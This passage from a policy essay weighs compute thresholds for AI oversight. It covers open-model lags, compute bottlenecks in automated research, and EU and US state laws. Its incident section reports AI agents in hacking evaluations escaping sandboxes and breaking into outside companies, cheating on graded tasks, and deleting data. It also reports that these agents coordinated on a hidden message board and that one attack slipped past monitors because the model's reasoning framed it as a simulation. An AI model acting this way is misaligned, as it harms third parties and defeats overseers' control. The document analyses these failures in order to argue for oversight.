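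A more serious criticism is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside the labs. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. These findings are a good reason not to treat 270 hours as a forecast of what an AI employee could do. They are less reassuring about hacking, which resembles the tests because an attacker can check whether each attempt worked.

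### The models that outsiders can't see

All these lags start from a closed model's public release, but the lab had the model earlier. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. If a lab used a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open model matched it three months after the release, the lab's lead was five months. An overseer with access to internal models could use all five months, while everyone else would have only the last three.

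There is little public evidence about the size of this internal lead. The best comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff saw results from unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found two internal models on METR's graph with the same dates as public ones. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes the internal and public models to be different versions of the same underlying models. The comparison shows how much better the internal versions were, but not how long Anthropic had been using them. Three weeks is also probably too low an estimate for some labs at some times. For example, OpenAI's internal Navier–Stokes model was significantly stronger than the public GPT-6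 Astra.

METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the rate they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

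The investigation also gives an idea of how long outside scrutiny takes. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is roughly how long time horizons take to double at the current pace (about 110 days).

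METR did this work with unusually good access and the company's cooperation. A regulator that had to request documents after a model's release would probably take longer.

### Does compute limit AI research?

If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the leading lab could pull away from everyone else in months, and an overseer would have less time to react to each new capability. People disagree about whether a shortage of compute would prevent this. More AI researchers can produce more ideas, but testing those ideas requires chips.

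Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question in terms that economists use for factories. They define research effort as

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The dispute is about σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better small experiments. When σ is below 1, adding more of one input has limited benefit without more of the other.

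To see how much this matters, set γ to 0.5, start with one unit of each input, and increase labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same:

| σ | Increase in research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

(At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

Algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. A is the current quality of the algorithms, φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Better algorithms let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A, which can speed up further improvement. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, this happens only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ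 greater than 1 fairly implausible, because then even a fixed number of human researchers could produce unlimited acceleration.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a lab can easily replace people with chips, it should respond by using far more compute per employee. The labs did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes.

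The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. They made this change because frontier models had grown so much that an experiment near their scale was getting more expensive, even though each operation was getting cheaper. The estimate of σ became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

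These estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one lab for one year, and on some strong assumptions. The labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest that research used several times as much compute as the final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

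METR's findings at Anthropic provide a newer and more direct test. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that more research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress while compute growth hasn't accelerated. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that compute could still become a constraint later. The table supports his caution. A doubling is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, but if σ is 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace under the table's weights. If the weight on compute were 0.2, the limit would be five times. We can't tell from one doubling how close the limit is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but also that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

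*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ), which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. A ratio above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate if compute isn't a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that labs could run short of compute for training or for running AI researchers, as well as for experiments. A lab with enough compute for one of these uses could therefore still be held back by another.

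How much overseers can learn from counting chips depends on whether experiments are the bottleneck in AI research. If they are, the labs with the most research compute should advance fastest, and a small secret project couldn't overtake them by running clever automated researchers on a few thousand chips. Concentration would matter more, and a large increase in a lab's compute would be a useful early warning.

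If labour can easily replace compute, a developer with a strong model and a modest cluster might also accelerate its progress. Compute would then be a weaker marker, but still useful, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. An overseer would also have to ask how much of the lab's research AI does and how quickly its internal models are improving. The evidence from Anthropic is a good reason to ask those questions now, whichever estimate of σ is more accurate.

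### What an overseer could do in the time available

Saying that compute gives the leading labs "a few months' lead" means little without specifying the capability, who leads and who follows, how long the lead lasts, and what an overseer could do in that time. For example, closed models had GLM-5.3's hacking ability six or seven months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. An overseer who knew this at the start could have required the leading lab to help the maintainers of important software find and fix weaknesses before then. This claim is specific enough that someone could disprove it by showing that maintainers can't work that fast.

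Overseers may not be able to act in time. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Finding a weakness early is therefore of limited use if the fix takes weeks to reach users. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

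In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) goes further and infers that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. That belief is probably right about capabilities that open models already have. But an early look at the next closed model can still help defenders, who need to know what is coming.

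Six months is too short for some other purposes. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment. Every open-weight lag in the table is shorter than that. If one lab waited a year on its own, others would probably release similar models first, perhaps with fewer safeguards. Amodei therefore wants companies and governments to coordinate the slowdown in a way that also preserves the labs' commercial advantage, in which he has an obvious interest.

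The lag of open models is mostly irrelevant to risks inside a lab. If an unreleased model starts to speed up research dangerously or attacks other systems, overseers have to act between the first signs and the harm. Nobody knows how long that would be, but a review that arrives 113 days later could easily come too late. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and says that Anthropic has committed to this. An evaluator with such access can look at a model while the lab is still training it, and might have time to object before anyone uses it.

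## Does a large compute budget say anything about a lab's safety practices?

A lab's compute affects how much harm a mistake could do, but doesn't show that the lab is more likely to make one. A large airline could kill far more people than the owner of a light aircraft, yet airlines have much better safety records. The argument for oversight therefore needs a separate reason to think the public can't rely on the labs' own practices.

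Incentives give some reason to expect a lab to take less care than the public would want if its mistakes hurt outsiders, competition rewards speed, and only the lab knows what went wrong. But companies in other industries face similar incentives and often behave well. The labs' record is better evidence, and the best-documented failure in that record is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

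### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an AI agent must find and exploit software weaknesses. Labs use such tests to learn how dangerous a model is before deciding what safeguards it needs. OpenAI (2026) says it had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet connection. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of it.

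The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for material that might help them pass the test, using login credentials they found online and more unknown flaws. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

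OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

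OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes its agents' break-in at another company partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they got it, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

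### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring, removed the agents from its systems and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

OpenAI was much slower. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, the day the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Staff connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, 12 days after the agents reached the internet.

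By then, OpenAI had missed several warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the service that supplied software to the agents. They took it offline and began fixing it.
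- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the message board. It concedes that, with hindsight, it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying the attack. Still, an inspector wouldn't have needed special insight to ask in June whether the monitoring covered the tests.

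After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its parameters and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also isolated its test systems more strictly and begun writing clearer rules about who can stop a run. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

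These changes did not prevent another containment failure. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

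OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the three hadn't noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. According to Anthropic, in all four incidents Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

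Anthropic is most worried about an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository of Python code, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

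Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. Anthropic was honest to publish the correction, but its first account of its own failure was too generous.

Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside testing company, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s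 AI* (2026).

We shouldn't count these as entirely separate failures. Meta and Google used the same contractor, and a single partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, so one company's mistakes could account for several cases. But the labs chose their contractors and let them test models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

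### Harm, secrecy and competition

OpenAI points out that the July attack didn't affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. OpenAI's research was also delayed and its reputation presumably suffered, but Hugging Face had no say in whether to run the risk. If courts reliably made labs pay for such damage, this reason for oversight would be weaker. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law.

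Outsiders also depend heavily on the labs for information. Two of Claude's victims learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic looked for them. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google kept quiet about Gemini's intrusions for months, until The Wall Street Journal reported them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because it covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of test. KQED also warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers didn't mean they had nothing to report. Within two months, Meta and Google had both confirmed intrusions.

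Even a willing lab controls much of what outsiders see. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions two days after the company's first announcement, and the full technical account took another five weeks. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information except the terms of the investigation. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

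METR also acknowledges that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to inspect would not need an invitation.

Competition's role is harder to show because OpenAI doesn't explain why it restarted the hacking tests so soon after the July outage. But the incentive to keep working is clear enough, since a lab with a three-month lead over the best open-weight model would lose about a third of it by stopping for a month. Anthropic gives "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" as one reason for the coordinated slowdown it wants.

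Several labs had promised to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned those promises, according to KQED. OpenAI's pauses show that a lab will sometimes stop without a binding promise, but in July OpenAI stopped only after its models had attacked another company.

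### The missing comparison with small developers

The known incidents don't show that large labs are more careless than small ones. They come from companies that have very capable models, run enormous numbers of tests and keep the transcripts, and no comparable group of small developers has searched its records and published the results.

More testing produces more incidents even when the level of care is the same. Anthropic's first search found six runs with intrusions among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. An equally careless developer that ran only 1,000 such tests on the same models would have about a 4% chance of at least one intrusion. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs were repeats of one test. That developer would probably have a clean record, but if it kept no transcripts, it couldn't check whether the record was accurate.

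A small developer may also have a clean record because its model is too weak to break into anything, in which case the record is little evidence that the developer is careful. This explanation is becoming less plausible as open-weight models get better at hacking, and developers that adapt those models could soon have similar accidents.

A lab's compute budget is therefore a poor predictor of carelessness, but oversight can be justified without predicting which labs are careless. It is justified if labs capable of causing serious harm make dangerous mistakes that their own checks don't reliably catch in time. Four of the five labs with the most compute have now disclosed incidents that support this. A handful of intrusions among hundreds of millions of transcripts is a less reassuring record than a lab might claim, because most of those transcripts didn't come from misconfigured hacking tests.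 Even a very low failure rate may be too high if a single failure can involve 700 agents.

### The case for large labs

Large labs can take precautions that small developers can't. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that it had begun to game its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken instructions or opportunities to cheat. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which a company with only 150 employees could not have done.

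Concentration also makes supervision more practical, because a regulator has only a few companies to watch. If the same compute were spread among thousands of companies, average safety practices might well be worse, and regulators would find it harder to notice. This is a good argument against breaking up the labs to improve safety, but not against inspecting them.

Outside ratings only partly support a link between large compute budgets and better safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, only a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D−. But Meta also got a D−, slightly below the D for Z.ai, which has far less compute. The grades depend partly on what companies choose to publish, so they can reflect openness as well as safety.

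Anthropic's large effort in the spring didn't prevent its models' later intrusions, either. The company admits that this work missed evaluations, especially outside evaluations. It had also been creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More compute lets a lab train and test more models, which gives its safety staff more to check. The size of that staff is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its workload.

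### Compute spent on safety

The amount of compute a lab devotes to safety might be a better measure of how careful it is than its total compute. OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

The team that was to use this compute lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

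Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would soon have covered only a small share of the company's compute, because the pledged amount was based on a single date and OpenAI's total grew quickly afterward. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI was using about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or just over 1% of what it used two years later. The pledge may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise that share.

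A promise to devote a fixed share of current compute to safety would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide what counts as safety work. The ExploitGym runs were safety tests by most definitions. OpenAI says its models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" trying to reach the internet, and all of it could have counted towards a safety target, including a legal minimum. Training a model to follow instructions is similarly hard to classify, because it makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

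Some safety work, such as monitoring agents, needs a lot of compute, so a lab that used almost none for safety could not be doing it well. But many of the missed opportunities in 2026 would have taken few resources. OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, which would have saved compute, and the other labs' contractors could have checked that their tests were offline.

An overseer would learn more from what share of training runs and tests a lab monitors, and how long staff take to stop a run after an alert, than from the lab's compute budget. It would also need to test whether the monitors work. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to catch sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the attack as a simulation.

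## How do current laws use compute thresholds?

Laws in the European Union and three American states use the number of operations used to train a model to help determine which labs are open to inspection. The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and California's is 10^26.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, because testing every model for danger would cost too much. Developers can estimate training compute early, since a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and companies plan it in detail. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft during training. If a lab rents its chips, the cloud provider can also confirm the amount of compute without seeing the model's design or training data.

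Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold spares small firms without a separate exemption. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $70 million and a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million. They assumed a low rental price for the chips and left out staff and experiments, so the full cost of developing such a model is much higher.

Above the threshold, test results would determine most of the safeguards. A few precautions could start at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full risk assessment. Rules about biased hiring software or copyright shouldn't depend on compute, because small models can cause the same problems.

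Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter duties should come with higher thresholds. The 2023 US order and the EU's AI Act did the opposite. The order mostly required reports, starting at 10^26 operations, while the Act requires developers to test models and reduce their risks from 10^25. The EU partly makes up for this by letting a developer argue that its model doesn't belong in the category subject to these duties.

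### The rules side by side

| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10^23 for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
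| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can add smaller models | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same revenue test | Close to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
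| Illinois SB 315 | Very similar scope to California's | Same revenue test | Close to California's, plus yearly audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Two American rules that didn't last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training run above 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A separate rule covered owners of large computing clusters, regardless of how the clusters were used. The order fits the idea of a threshold as a filter well, since crossing it led mainly to disclosure.

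California's SB 1047 would have gone much further. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly before training it. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

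The bill applied only if the training run also cost more than $100 million. At the price Heim and Koessler give, that sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. AI chips' performance per dollar was doubling about every two years, so the cost test would have exempted larger and larger runs. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but not the cost test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics objected to its new liability for harms, its shutdown requirement and its requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. The customer identification requirement would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. None of the later state bills compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal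 Framework* includes a shutdown requirement.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because abilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has abilities at that level.

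Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing its method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep counting, because later training could take the model over it.

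A developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, or forecast results if the model isn't finished. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats a model as risky even when the developer is managing the risk.

When considering an exemption, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the standard rises as AI improves. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have had little chance of an exemption in 2023, when few models were larger. It should have a better chance now, unless its developer has unusually efficient methods.

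The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power lets the EU respond to a small but dangerous model without changing the law. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

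The EU AI Act's duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market. A model used only inside a company can count if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The Act therefore probably wouldn't have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

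### California's law and the two that followed

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped most of SB 1047's requirements. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one above the threshold and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or begun to. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model it releases. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

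The heavier duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

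As Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework but doesn't specify what standards or methods the framework must include. This is close to what Heim and Koessler wanted, because compute helps determine which companies must write a framework, while their own risk assessments determine what goes into it. The weakness is that a company can write an undemanding framework, and no outside auditor has to check whether the company follows it. An earlier version of the bill required audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

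By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this, two criteria that are also among Heim and Koessler's main reasons for using compute. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the compute threshold would take new legislation.

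New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's law but moved closer to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

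Illinois added the audits that California and New York had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three state laws are otherwise very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits and the duty to have a safety framework both start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If METR's estimate of AI progress holds, the length of task that models can complete will double about three or four times before the audits begin.

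### How to count the operations

The EU guidelines give the most detailed public rules for counting. A developer can use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, or it can start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100s for a total of 370,000 chip-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, meaning the chips achieved half their peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

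Either way, the estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25 and still met the accuracy requirement. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, although chips can perform low-precision operations much faster.

The harder question is which operations belong in the total. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with some exceptions:

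| Compute used for | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
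| Safety tests and other diagnostics | No |
| Experiments that contribute only by teaching the researchers something | No |

Excluding safety tests from the compute count is sensible, because counting them would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. Experiments are hard to include because nobody can say which model a failed experiment belongs to.

California's SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that developers would otherwise have to recalculate the total for every fine-tuned version. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

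The 1% figure is a weak argument today because it comes from 2024, before reinforcement learning became central to frontier models. Even then, Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They wanted regulators to catch those improvements by testing the finished model. That would work for any model the regulator already knows about, but not for one that stays below the threshold because the law does not count part of its training.

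### When one company modifies another's model

A company that adapts someone else's model usually adds little compute. The EU makes the company responsible for the modified model only if the changes are significant, and it treats using more than a third of the original training compute as a sign that they are. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model, so another company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on further training to exceed that threshold.

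If a company modifying a model with systemic risk can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original, the threshold for its modification is a third of the EU's threshold for such models, or 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. A company that uses more than that must notify the Commission and takes on the same duties as any other developer of such a model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to qualify. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the EU treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total.

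SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for modifications, 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 appears to be much more lenient, because it counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26-operation threshold. A company could then fine-tune an open-weight model whose original training exceeded the threshold without becoming a frontier developer.

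### A model covered in Europe but not in California

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans a model with 100 billion active parameters. An earlier model of the same size writes practice problems for it, and the company keeps a tenth of them as training text. After pre-training, the new model learns by reinforcement from its own attempts at problems, which takes about eight operations per parameter for each token, two to write it and six to learn from it. The operations are:

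- **pre-training on 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24
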